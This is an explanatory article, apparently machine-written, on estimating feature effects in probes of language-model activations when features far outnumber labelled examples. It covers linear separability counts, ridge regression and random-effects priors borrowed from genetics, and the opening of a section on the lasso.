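# Estimating many small feature effects from few labelled examples in AI probing

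## The problem of having more features than labelled examples

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of a neural network's input or behaviour from the numbers inside the network. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers use probes on large language models to find out whether a model's internal state carries particular information, and which parts of that state correlate with a behaviour. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) lists sentiment, hallucination, truthfulness, refusal, uncertainty and answer accuracy among the targets of probing.

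A modern model produces thousands of internal numbers for every input, but people often have to read each example to label it, so there are only tens or hundreds of labels. With more numbers than examples, an unrestricted probe can match any labels, even random ones. Estimating how much each number matters therefore requires an assumption that the labels cannot supply. Researchers can assume that all the effects are small, that nearly all of them are zero, or that they follow a common distribution whose shape can be estimated from the data. Alternatively, they can estimate fewer quantities instead of individual effects. Geneticists have worked on the same problem for decades, because they usually have far more DNA variants than people to study.

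### From transcripts to a table of numbers

Suppose a researcher has 100 transcripts of conversations with a language model. She reads each one and labels it 1 if the model agreed with a false claim by the user, and 0 if it did not.

For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation at the last token as a summary of the whole input, and the researcher can do the same. If the layer has 4,096 coordinates, her 100 labelled examples give a table with 100 rows and 4,096 columns. Each column is a feature, a predictor read from inside the model.

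She could also pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained without labels to represent each activation with a few active units from a very long list. Many researchers prefer SAE units because single units are often easier to interpret than single coordinates. With 16,384 units, the table has four times as many columns but the same number of rows. Many of the columns will contain only zeros because their units are inactive on all 100 transcripts.

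Statisticians write n for the number of labelled examples and p for the number of features. Here n is 100 and p is 4,096 or 16,384. Even with many more labelled examples, p can still exceed n. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe on 5,376 activation coordinates with 2,625 training examples. Those examples came from only 226 families of cases, so they probably carried less information than 2,625 unrelated ones would have. Labels are easier to get when researchers can write texts to fit them, which they can't do when the labels describe a model's own behaviour. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the two classes are "testing" and "deployment" contexts, and the researchers obtained 480 probes from six datasets and 80 layers.

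### Linear and logistic probes

When the behaviour is a score, such as a rating of flattery from 0 to 10, the usual probe is linear:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ + error

Here y is the score, x₁ to xₚ are the features of one transcript and β₀ is the intercept. The coefficient βⱼ is the effect of feature j, meaning the change in the predicted score when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The marginal effect of a feature is its coefficient in a probe that uses that feature alone. The two can differ greatly, since a feature with no effect can still have a marginal effect if it is correlated with a feature that does have an effect. Neither kind of effect is a causal claim, because changing the feature inside the running model may change the behaviour in a different way than the coefficient suggests.

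For yes-or-no labels the standard choice is the logistic probe. It forms the same weighted sum, s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, and turns it into a probability:

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

An effect is now a change in the log-odds. If βⱼ is 0.7, one more unit of feature j roughly doubles the odds that the model agreed with the false claim.

One feature may range over hundredths and another over tens, so Gao and colleagues standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An effect is then the change per standard deviation. They compute the means and standard deviations from the training transcripts only and apply them unchanged to the held-out test transcripts, so that the probe uses no information about the test transcripts before the test. If a feature never varies in training, they replace its zero standard deviation with 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but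 the training data still hold no information about that feature's effect.

### A toy data set with too many answers

A small example has two transcripts and three features. The transcripts have feature values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and behaviour scores 1 and 0, and the model has no intercept. An exact fit needs β₁ + β₃ = 1 and β₂ + β₃ = 0. These two equations leave one of the three unknowns free, so the coefficients (1 − t, −t, t) fit both transcripts perfectly for any t.

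| t | Effects | Features with a non-zero effect | Prediction for (1, 1, 2) | Prediction for (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2) | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | (0, −1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | (−9, −10, 10) | 3 | 1 | 10 |

At t = 0, only the first feature has an effect. At t = 1, the first feature has no effect and the other two have opposite effects. Both solutions fit the data equally well, because moving along the direction (−1, −1, 1) changes the effects but not the two fitted scores. Every solution also gives the row (1, 1, 2) a score of 1, because that row is the sum of the two training rows. The row (0, 0, 1) is not a linear combination of the training rows, so its predicted score depends on t and can be any number.

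The scores also provide no check on the fit, because the vectors (a − t, b − t, t) fit any pair of scores (a, b) exactly.

The researcher's real table behaves the same way on a larger scale. With an intercept, she has 4,097 unknowns and 100 equations, which leaves at least 3,997 free directions. With the SAE units, there are at least 16,285 free directions. As long as no row is a linear combination of the others, the probe fits any list of 100 scores exactly, so it always explains 100 per cent of the variance in the training data.

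### Why perfect separation proves nothing

Yes-or-no labels seem easier to fit, since the probe only has to put each transcript on the correct side of a boundary. Two classes are linearly separable if some flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) has all the examples of one class on one side and all those of the other class on the opposite side. Three points in the plane that are not all on one line have eight possible labellings, and a line can separate the classes in all of them. Four points, no three of them on one line, have sixteen labellings, and a line can separate the classes in fourteen. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put one diagonal pair in one class and the other pair in the other class.

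The standard reference for the general count is Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, although Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying theorem to Schläfli in the nineteenth century. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let C(n, d) be the number of labellings of n points in d dimensions that a boundary through the origin can separate, and add one more point. For some of the old labellings a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, and a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side, so each of these labellings becomes two. The rest fix the new point's side and remain one each. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(n, d − 1) labellings of the doubling kind. Hence

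C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

and, starting from a single point, which can take two labels,

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

An intercept lets the boundary lie away from the origin and acts as one extra dimension, so a probe with p features has d = p + 1. When n is at most p + 1, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient for n − 1. These add up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the count is 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. A probe on 4,096 coordinates can therefore separate any labelling of up to 4,097 transcripts, and it would have reached perfect training accuracy on 100 transcripts whatever labels the researcher had given them.

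With somewhat more than p + 1 examples, a linear probe can still separate most random labellings. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) puts the separating capacity at two random patterns per adjustable weight. With d weights, exactly half of all labellings are separable at n = 2d, and for large d the proportion drops abruptly around that point. For a probe with 4,096 coordinates and a bias term, the halfway mark is 8,194 transcripts, and at 6,000 a random labelling would still almost certainly be separable.

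The training transcripts also don't determine how a new transcript should be labelled. Cover called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training data perfectly gives it the first label and another gives it the second. With 100 transcripts and 4,096 features, every new point is ambiguous, because adding it with either label makes only 101 points, far fewer than the 4,097 that a boundary can fit under any labelling. Cover left out two things that help in practice. Examples of one class often lie close together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both amount to extra assumptions, and probes that work on new data depend on assumptions of this kind.

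The count assumes that the points are in general position, which roughly means that no small group of them lines up by accident. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They show that the number of separable labellings cannot exceed C(n, r), where r is the rank of the feature rows, meaning the number of independent directions among them. If 100 rows had rank 30, fewer than one labelling in 10,000 would be separable. But the correction matters only if the rows are exactly dependent, as when two transcripts have identical features. A hundred different transcripts in 4,096 dimensions will normally give independent rows, which are separable under any labelling.

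*Statistical Verification of Linear Classifiers* (Zhiyanov, Shklyaev and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that two samples from the same normal distribution can be separated by chance when there are two features. For 50 examples in each class, the bound is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁷. The paper also tests a classifier that predicts breast cancer recurrence from the activity of two genes in 32 patients. It made four errors (p ≈ 0.002), whereas the best classifier for shuffled labels made ten (p = 0.76). The number of training errors can therefore be used to distinguish a real pattern from a random one when there are two features, but not when there are 4,096 features and 100 transcripts, because the true and shuffled labels then both give zero errors.

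Separation also leaves the logistic fit without a finite solution. The fit minimises the average loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the weighted sum s for an example with label 1 and −s for an example with label 0. In the toy data set, if the scores 1 and 0 are treated as labels, the effects (c, −c, 0) give both examples a margin of c. The loss is 0.313 at c = 1 and 0.000045 at c = 10, and it keeps falling towards zero as c grows but never reaches it, so no set of coefficients is best. Software returns a finite answer only because it stops at some point, and the size of the reported effects then depends on the stopping rule. Gao and colleagues, who found separating boundaries in 152 of the 168 layers they tested, add a penalty for large coefficients, which restores a finite solution as long as both classes occur in the training data.

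### Bias, variance and the test set

A probe's training error is its error on the examples it learned from, and its test error is its error on examples left out of the fit. Only test error measures how well the probe predicts new examples. With few labels, test error is uncertain. If a researcher holds out 20 transcripts and the probe gets 16 right, its estimated accuracy is 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

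To see where test error comes from, imagine that the researcher could repeat the study many times, each time with 100 fresh transcripts. Her probes would differ from study to study. The variance of a prediction measures how much it moves between studies, and its bias is the distance between its average and the correct value. For a linear probe the expected squared error on a new transcript is

noise + bias² + variance

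where the noise is the part of the behaviour that no probe on these features could predict. An unrestricted fit that reproduces every training score also reproduces the noise in it, so its variance is often large, though with very many features the test error can fall again (a pattern known as double descent). More labels bring the variance down. In *Before the Choice* the score on one control rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852.

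The other way to reduce variance is to accept some bias. Suppose a feature's true effect is 0.1, and its estimate is right on average but has a standard error of 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Halving the estimate lowers its average to 0.05, a bias of 0.05, and its standard error to 0.1. The expected squared error is then 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125, less than a third of what it was. If the true effect were 1, the same halving would raise the error from 0.04 to 0.26. Whether shrinking the estimates helps therefore depends on the sizes of the true effects, which the researcher is still trying to estimate.

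### Three aims that need different amounts of data

A researcher may want to predict the behaviour in new transcripts, to estimate the effect of each feature, or to learn how many features matter and how much of the behaviour they explain together. These goals are easy to confuse, and a data set large enough for one can be far too small for another.

A model can predict correctly even if its estimated feature effects are wrong. In the toy table, every solution gave the same prediction for the row (1, 1, 2) but different effects for all three features. Real features overlap heavily, and if two of them always take the same value, the data determine only the sum of their effects. That sum is enough for prediction, but no number of transcripts can show how it divides between the two features.

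The results of Gao and colleagues also show that a method can do better on one of the first two aims and worse on the other. They dropped a random fifth of the training data, refitted, and repeated this 20 times to measure how far each method's coefficient vector turned. A method that takes the difference between the two class averages gave steadier directions on average than their own probe, but its test accuracy, averaged over layers, was about 7 points lower. A method that ignored the labels altogether would be perfectly steady, so stability is a sign of low variance but doesn't show whether the direction is biased.

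Even excellent prediction on new data is little evidence of how the model arranges its information. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden quantities into networks with random, untrained weights. Once the networks had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, just as it did from trained networks. The difference appeared only in predicting the features from the quantities, which explained about 0.2 of the features' variance in a wide random network and 0.99 in a network of the same width trained with a penalty on large weights. This was a simulation, and the real networks in the study were vision models, but the argument applies to any sufficiently rich set of features.

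As a rough calculation, suppose that 4,096 standardised features are uncorrelated and together explain half the variance of a behaviour score, in equal parts. Each effect is then about 0.011 standard deviations. With 100 transcripts, the standard error of a single marginal estimate is about 0.1, nine times the effect, and it would take about 33,000 transcripts for a typical effect to reach twice its standard error. Estimating the total share of variance explained takes far less data, because the errors of thousands of weak estimates partly cancel when one adds up their squares and subtracts what chance alone would contribute. With about 1,000 transcripts, the standard error of this share would be about 0.1, although the individual effects would still be undetectable. With 100 transcripts, the standard error would be about 0.9, too large to be useful for a quantity that must lie between 0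 and 1.

Counting the features that matter is harder than measuring how much of the behaviour they explain together. The solutions in the toy table fit equally well but have one, two or three non-zero effects. Two identical features explain the same share of the behaviour whether one has the whole effect or each has half. The share therefore has a definite value, but the count doesn't until someone adds a rule for choosing among equally good solutions.

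## Ridge regression and the random-effects prior

A researcher with only one noisy estimate can't judge whether halving it would help, because that depends on the size of the true effect. If she has hundreds of estimates, she can use their spread to gauge roughly how large the effects are and decide how far to shrink all the estimates. Ridge regression applies this shrinkage to a probe by keeping every feature and pulling all the coefficients towards zero. Its supporters in statistics and genetics argue that when effects are many and small, a method that keeps only a few features throws away most of the signal.

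### Why joint shrinkage beats separate estimates

Suppose the researcher has m raw estimates, each equal to a true effect plus independent error with variance V. On average, the square of a raw estimate equals the square of the true effect plus V. If the squares average little more than V, the estimates are mostly noise and she should shrink them hard. In 1961 James and Stein published an estimator that multiplies every raw estimate by

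1 − (m − 2)V / (sum of the squared raw estimates)

In *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, Datta and Ghosh (2012) trace the idea to a 1956 paper by Stein. He proved that, with three or more estimates, shrinkage of this kind has a lower total expected squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true effects are. Efron and Morris popularized the method in the 1970s with an explanation of it. If the true effects are draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A, the best multiplier is A/(A + V), and the James–Stein formula estimates that multiplier from the data.

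Suppose there are 100 effects with a typical size of 0.1, and the raw estimates have a standard error of 0.2, so that A = 0.01 and V = 0.04. The raw estimates then have a total expected squared error of 4. If A were known, multiplying each estimate by 0.2 would reduce the total to 0.8. If the multiplier has to be estimated, the total is 0.864, by a formula that Datta and Ghosh prove. With three effects, estimating the multiplier reduces the total by a smaller proportion, from 0.12 to 0.088.

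The guarantee applies to the total error, not to the error on each effect. If 99 effects have size 0.1 and one has size 1, the multiplier is about 0.35. The total expected squared error falls from 4 to about 1.3, but the error on the one large effect rises from 0.04 to about 0.43.

### The case against selecting features

Geneticists met this problem when they began testing hundreds of thousands of DNA markers against a trait and publishing only the significant ones. *Estimating Effects and Making Predictions from Genome-Wide Marker Data* (Goddard, Wray and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a marker with a true effect of 1.0 and a standard error of 1.0. If researchers report it only when the estimate exceeds 2.0, the reported estimates average about 2.5. This exaggeration is called the winner's curse, and it also occurs when a researcher reports the ten SAE units with the largest coefficients.

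Raw estimates are unbiased in the usual sense, because over repeated studies of one marker they average to its true effect. Goddard and colleagues argue that scientists who pick out the largest estimates need a different property, which is that the true effects of all markers with an estimate of 0.3 should average 0.3. They simulated 100,000 markers whose effects and errors had equal variance. The largest raw estimates overstated the true effects, and halving every estimate removed the exaggeration for any selection cut-off. A follow-up study planned from the raw estimates would be too small, because its designers would overestimate the effects.

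Selection can also lose most of the signal. When Goddard and colleagues wrote, three large studies had found 41 markers for human height. Together these explained about 6 per cent of the variance, although about 80 per cent is heritable. Some of the gap may come from causal variants that the measured markers track poorly. But Goddard and colleagues also thought that many effects might be too small to detect even with tens of thousands of people, and a method that discards undetected markers loses those effects.

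### From a normal prior to the ridge penalty

The random-effects prior is the assumption that the p effects are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². "Random" here describes the spread of effects across features. Each feature still has one fixed effect, the same in every transcript. Suppose also that the errors in the behaviour scores are normal with variance σ². The probability of a set of effects given the data is then highest where this sum is lowest:

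(1/2σ²) × (sum of squared errors) + (1/2τ²) × (sum of squared effects)

Multiplying by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum, and it gives the ridge criterion:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared effects), with λ = σ²/τ²

So the penalty λ is the noise variance σ² divided by the variance of the effects τ², which means estimates are shrunk more when labels are noisier and less when effects are larger. If the p features are standardised, the explained share, which is the share of the variance in behaviour that they account for together, is h = pτ²/(pτ² + σ²). In *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction*, Frouin, Dandine-Roulland and colleagues (2020) use this to write the penalty as λ = p(1 − h)/h. The intercept normally carries no penalty, so researchers subtract the mean from the scores and from each feature before fitting.

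With X for the table of features and y for the scores, the solution is

β̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Adding λ to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible even when p exceeds n, so ridge regression has exactly one solution. Under the assumptions of normal effects and normal noise, this solution is both the most probable set of effects and their posterior mean, and no other estimator has a lower expected squared error.

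Animal breeders reached the same estimator by another route and called it the best linear unbiased predictor, or BLUP. Henderson developed it from 1950 onwards for models with random effects, and Robinson reviewed its uses in 1991. "Linear" means that the estimates are weighted sums of the scores, and "unbiased" means that the errors average zero over repeated draws of the effects. In the simplest case, a breeder estimates a bull's effect on milk yield from n daughters by multiplying their average deviation from the herd by n/(n + λ), so the estimate for a bull with λ daughters is half of that average.

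Datta and Ghosh prove that, for models of this simple kind, BLUP has the smallest mean squared error of all linear unbiased predictors if the means and variances are right, whether or not the distributions are normal. But if the effects are not normal, a nonlinear method may do better.

### The dual form

For 16,384 SAE units, XᵀX has about 268 million entries. The same estimates also follow from

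β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

where XXᵀ has one row and one column per transcript, so 100 transcripts need only 10,000 entries. The two forms agree because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) are the same matrix.

Each entry of XXᵀ measures how similar two transcripts are in their features. The probe predicts a new transcript's score by adding up that transcript's similarities to the labelled ones, each multiplied by a weight that comes from their scores. Goddard and colleagues describe the same equivalence in genetics, where the matrix of marker similarities replaces the pedigree as the measure of how closely two animals are related.

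The toy data set, with feature rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and scores 1 and 0, needs only a 2-by-2 matrix. Here XXᵀ has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere. With λ = 1, the two transcripts get weights of 3/8 and −1/8, and the effects are

3/8 × (1, 0, 1) − 1/8 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.375, −0.125, 0.25)

As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach 2/3 and −1/3 and the effects approach (2/3, −1/3, 1/3). This is the exact fit with t = 1/3, and it has the smallest sum of squared effects of any exact fit: 2/3, compared with 1 for the solution that uses only the first feature.

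### Shrinkage by direction

Ridge shrinks some combinations of features much more than others. The singular value decomposition of X gives a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a number d² that measures how strongly the transcripts spread along it. In the toy data, d² is 3 for the direction (1, 1, 2), 1 for (1, −1, 0) and 0 for (−1, −1, 1). The minimum-norm fit is 1/6 × (1, 1, 2) + 1/2 × (1, −1, 0). Ridge multiplies the part of this fit along each direction by

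d² / (d² + λ)

With λ = 1, the multipliers are 3/4 and 1/2. They reduce 1/6 to 1/8 and 1/2 to 1/4, which gives (0.375, −0.125, 0.25) again. The coefficient for the free direction is zero.

The sum of these multipliers is the effective degrees of freedom of the fit. It measures how closely the probe can follow the training scores, on the same scale as the number of coefficients in an ordinary regression.

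| λ | Effects | Fitted scores (observed: 1 and 0) | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (0.667, −0.333, 0.333) | 1 and 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.375, −0.125, 0.250) | 0.625 and 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 10 | (0.084, −0.007, 0.077) | 0.161 and 0.070 | 0.32 |

At λ = 10 the first and third effects are nearly equal and the second has almost disappeared. This happens because ridge estimates become proportional to the marginal ones as λ grows (Zhao and Zhu, 2019, *Cross-trait prediction accuracy of high-dimensional ridge-type estimators in genome-wide association studies*). A strongly penalised coefficient is therefore only slightly adjusted for the other features and, like a marginal effect, can come entirely from its feature's correlation with them.

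Correlation also affects how ridge divides an effect among features. If two features are identical and their effects must add up to 0.6, the penalty is λ × 0.18 when each gets 0.3 and λ × 0.36 when one gets everything, so ridge splits the effect equally. In an SAE with ten near-copies of one unit, ridge would assign ten modest coefficients where a smaller SAE might have one large coefficient, and a ranking of single units would understate the importance of the group.

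Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which helps ridge if the behaviour depends on the high-variance directions. For 5,000 standardised features and 100 transcripts, the d² values add up to 500,000. With λ = 5,000, ridge keeps 95 per cent of the unpenalised estimate along a direction with a fifth of that total, but only 9 per cent along a direction with a thousandth of it. Ridge will therefore mostly miss a behaviour that depends on a direction along which the transcripts barely differ.

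Scaling the features also changes the prior. Goddard and colleagues count the copies of each DNA variant and give every variant the same effect variance per copy, so rare variants contribute little to the trait. Frouin and colleagues standardise the variants, so rare and common ones have the same expected contribution. The difference can be extreme for SAE units. If a unit is active on one transcript in 100, its standardised value there is almost 10, and that transcript largely determines its coefficient.

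### A scale example with 5,000 features

Suppose a researcher has 100 labelled transcripts, and 5,000 independent standardised features explain half the variance of a behaviour score with variance 1. Then the variance of the effects is τ² = 0.5/5,000 = 0.0001, so a typical effect is 0.01. The noise variance is 0.5, so the ridge penalty is λ = 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000.

For independent features, XXᵀ is close to 5,000 times the identity matrix, and adding λ brings this to about 10,000 times the identity. The ridge estimates are therefore about Xᵀy/10,000. Because Xᵀy is 100 times the marginal estimates, each ridge estimate is about 1 per cent of the corresponding marginal estimate. Comparing variances gives the same answer, because the noise variance of a marginal estimate is about 0.01, a hundred times the variance of the true effects.

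The largest of the 5,000 raw estimates would be nearly 0.4 by chance alone, and ridge reduces it to about 0.004. This shrinkage removes the exaggeration, but the data still provide little information about any one effect, and the standard deviation of its uncertainty falls only from 0.01 before the data to 0.00995 after. The fit still has about 50 effective degrees of freedom and follows the training scores fairly closely, yet it would explain only about 0.5 per cent of the variance on new transcripts. Predictions would usually be better with correlated features, because there are fewer separate directions to estimate.

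### Estimating the variance of the effects

In practice the researcher knows neither τ² nor σ². Geneticists usually estimate both by restricted maximum likelihood (REML), without estimating the individual effects first. If the features matter, transcripts with similar features should have similar scores, to a degree that depends on τ². When the intercept is the only unpenalised term, the calculation goes as follows.

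1. Subtract the mean from the scores and from each feature. This leaves n − 1 independent pieces of information about the variances. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the estimated mean as if it were known, so its variance estimates tend to come out too small, as when someone divides a sum of squares by n instead of n − 1. "Restricted" refers to this correction.
2. Compute XXᵀ and its eigenvectors, leaving out the constant one that the centring has emptied. Multiply each eigenvector by the scores to get a rotated score z. Under the model the rotated scores are independent, with mean 0 and variance τ²d² + σ².
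3. Find the values of τ² and σ² that minimise the sum, over all the rotated scores, of log(τ²d² + σ²) + z²/(τ²d² + σ²). This amounts roughly to drawing a straight line through a plot of z² against d². The slope is τ² and the intercept is σ².
4. Set λ = σ²/τ² and compute the ridge effects.

Step 3 has no closed formula, so software starts from a guess and improves it. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses simple updates for ordinary maximum likelihood and reports that they usually converge within three rounds. Each round uses the current λ to compute the ridge effects and the effective degrees of freedom. The new τ² is the sum of squared effects divided by the effective degrees of freedom, and the new σ² is the sum of squared errors divided by n minus the effective degrees of freedom. The new λ is σ²/τ².

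In the toy data, these updates take λ from 1 to 1.19 and then to 1.40, and it keeps rising without limit. This happens because both rotated scores have a square of 0.5, even though d² is 3 for one and 1 for the other, so the best-fitting line is flat and the estimate of τ² is zero. The two transcripts contain no evidence that the features matter, and this procedure would set every effect to zero, whereas the minimum-norm fit reproduces both scores exactly.

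The line is hard to fit when the d² values are close together. In the scale example with independent features, they lie between about 3,700 and 6,500. With 99 noisy points, that range is too narrow to separate the slope from the intercept precisely, so the explained share has a standard error of about 0.9. Correlated features spread the d² values out, which makes τ² easier to estimate.

Maximum likelihood chooses λ using all the labelled examples, while cross-validation chooses it by prediction error on held-out examples. The two methods often give similar values. In one example from *Fast Marginal Likelihood Estimation of the Ridge Parameter(s) in Ridge Regression* (2014), the λ with the highest likelihood was close to the one with the lowest squared error in the estimated effects.

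### Changes for yes-or-no labels

A researcher with yes-or-no labels can code them as 0 and 1 and run the same linear calculation, as You and colleagues do with class labels. This is quick, but the share of variance explained then depends on how common the behaviour is. Geneticists often convert this share to the scale of a hidden, normally distributed score and assume the label is 1 when that score passes a threshold. If the sample has the same proportion of positives as the population, the conversion multiplies the share by about 1.6 when half the labels are positive and by about 4.5 when 5 per cent are.

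The other option is a logistic probe with a normal prior, which minimises

(sum of the logistic losses) + (1/2τ²) × (sum of squared effects)

This formula has no separate σ², because the probability of a label already determines its noise. One yes-or-no label is roughly equivalent to a measurement of the log-odds with an error variance of at least 4. The posterior is no longer normal, so its peak and mean differ, and the likelihood of τ² has no exact formula. Software usually fits a normal curve around the peak and re-estimates τ² from that curve, but with few labels this approximation tends to make the estimate of τ² too small.

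Probing studies often fix the penalty instead. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) set the software option C to 1.0 for their main linear probes, because someone with very few positive examples can't spare any for tuning. Ignoring the extra weight they gave the rarer class, C = 1 corresponds to τ² = 1. For 5,000 independent standardised features, that prior would give the log-odds a standard deviation of about 71, so nearly every predicted probability would be very close to 0 or 1. Reducing that standard deviation to 2 would require a C of 0.0008.

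A badly chosen C may do little harm to the scores that Tyagi and Heimersheim report, which depend only on how the probe ranks examples. Zhao and Zhu show for linear models that λ hardly changes the squared correlation between predictions and new outcomes when p is more than about five times n and the features are independent. The estimated effect sizes and predicted probabilities depend much more on λ.

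Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, put a normal prior on the weights of a probe for yes-or-no labels. To get an exact formula for the posterior, they replace each label with artificial normal observations of two hidden functions whose difference is the log-odds. The method distinguishes a vague concept from one with too few examples. With one labelled picture of a rabbit, their probe on an image model gave another rabbit a probability of 0.96. After they added a dog as a negative example, the probability fell to 0.6, because the model represented rabbits and dogs similarly. The user sets the scale of the prior, so the method doesn't learn τ² from the labels.

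### Variance models on language-model features

Searches found no study that estimates τ² for the units of an SAE and uses it to relate those units to a model's behaviour. The closest work is by You et al., who estimate both variances for the features of pre-trained networks but use the resulting likelihood to rank networks for a new task, not to study the effects.

Other papers use parts of this approach. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses ridge regression to predict human brain activity from SAE features, but only after keeping the 8,000 most strongly associated features and selecting among those with a lasso-type penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts reading times using mixed models with random effects for readers and test items, but not for SAE features. *Can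 Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) combines Bayesian linear probes on hidden states to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and selects among the probes with a penalised regression as its final step. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses a normal prior to predict activations from the values of arithmetic concepts, rather than the reverse.

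In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) estimate the effects of SAE features on behaviour. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features, remove different subsets of them and measure how the output changes. This gives 256 measurements for 17 coefficients, which is enough for ordinary least squares without a prior. The estimated effects are causal but specific to each prompt, and the method requires an outcome that a computer can measure hundreds of times without a human label.

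Researchers could run existing REML software on a table of SAE features as easily as on a table of DNA markers, so the lack of such analyses probably reflects habit more than technical difficulty. Until someone does one, the claim that model behaviours depend on many small effects has no direct support from this method.

### Large effects under a common prior

Critics object that a single τ² over-shrinks large effects. Suppose one of the 5,000 features in the scale example has an effect of 0.5 and explains a quarter of the variance. Its marginal estimate would be more than five standard errors from zero, enough to stand out among 5,000 tests. Ridge with λ = 5,000 would shrink the estimate to about 0.005. Under the normal prior, an effect of 0.5 is 50 standard deviations from the mean, so ridge treats nearly all of the estimate as noise.

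Goddard and colleagues accept that BLUP shrinks all estimates with the same standard error by the same proportion, while other priors shrink small estimates more than large ones. They think the best method is the one whose assumed distribution of effects is closest to the real one. In the evidence they cite, other methods improved only slightly on BLUP for milk production in dairy cattle, but a small proportion of the markers was enough for coat colour in mice, which depends on a few known genes.

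The objection matters less when the aim is prediction. Zhao and Zhu show that for a given explained share, ratio of features to examples and pattern of correlations, ridge's accuracy on new data doesn't depend on how many effects are non-zero. A selection method, by contrast, can predict better when few are. The objection still holds for a researcher who wants to interpret individual coefficients, because an estimate of 0.005 is wrong when the true effect is 0.5.

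If a researcher suspects in advance that a particular feature has a large effect, she can leave its coefficient unpenalised and apply the common prior to the rest, as breeders do with fixed effects. If she chooses the feature because its estimate in the same data is large, the winner's curse returns and that estimate tends to be too large. Priors that mix small and large effects remove the need to choose features by hand, but they require estimating more quantities from the same few labels.

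## Selecting a few features with the lasso and sparse probes

Researchers who expect only a few features to matter prefer methods that, unlike ridge regression, set most coefficients to exactly zero. That expectation is more plausible for sparse autoencoder features than for raw activation coordinates.

### The case for a short list

An SAE approximates an activation x as a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions:

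x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

The directions dᵢ are the same for every input, and the weights fᵢ(x) are the activities of the units. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), individual units in a well-trained SAE correspond to individual meaningful concepts. A concept spread over hundreds of activation coordinates should then be represented by one or a few units, so a probe for it should need only a few non-zero effects.

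With a list of ten units, a researcher can also read the transcripts on which each unit is most active, describe what they have in common and test the description on new transcripts. She can't do this for 16,384 coefficients. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited than many other methods to listing unknown concepts that predict a target, though those methods can act on a concept the researcher already has in mind.

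Estimating fewer coefficients also takes fewer labels. If the researcher knew in advance which ten features mattered, an ordinary regression on 100 transcripts would estimate each effect with a standard error of about a tenth of the noise standard deviation. Finding the ten takes extra labels, but under favourable conditions the number of extra labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

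The argument has a gap, because SAE training makes few units active on each input but doesn't guarantee that few units matter for a behaviour. A model might agree with false claims about medicine, history and the user's own poetry, with different units active in each case. Each transcript would then have few active units, even though the behaviour as a whole depended on hundreds.

### How the lasso produces exact zeros

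The direct way to find the best ten features is to try every set of ten, but 16,384 features have about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a method that avoids the search. The lasso (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of absolute effects)

For yes-or-no labels, the logistic losses replace the squared errors.

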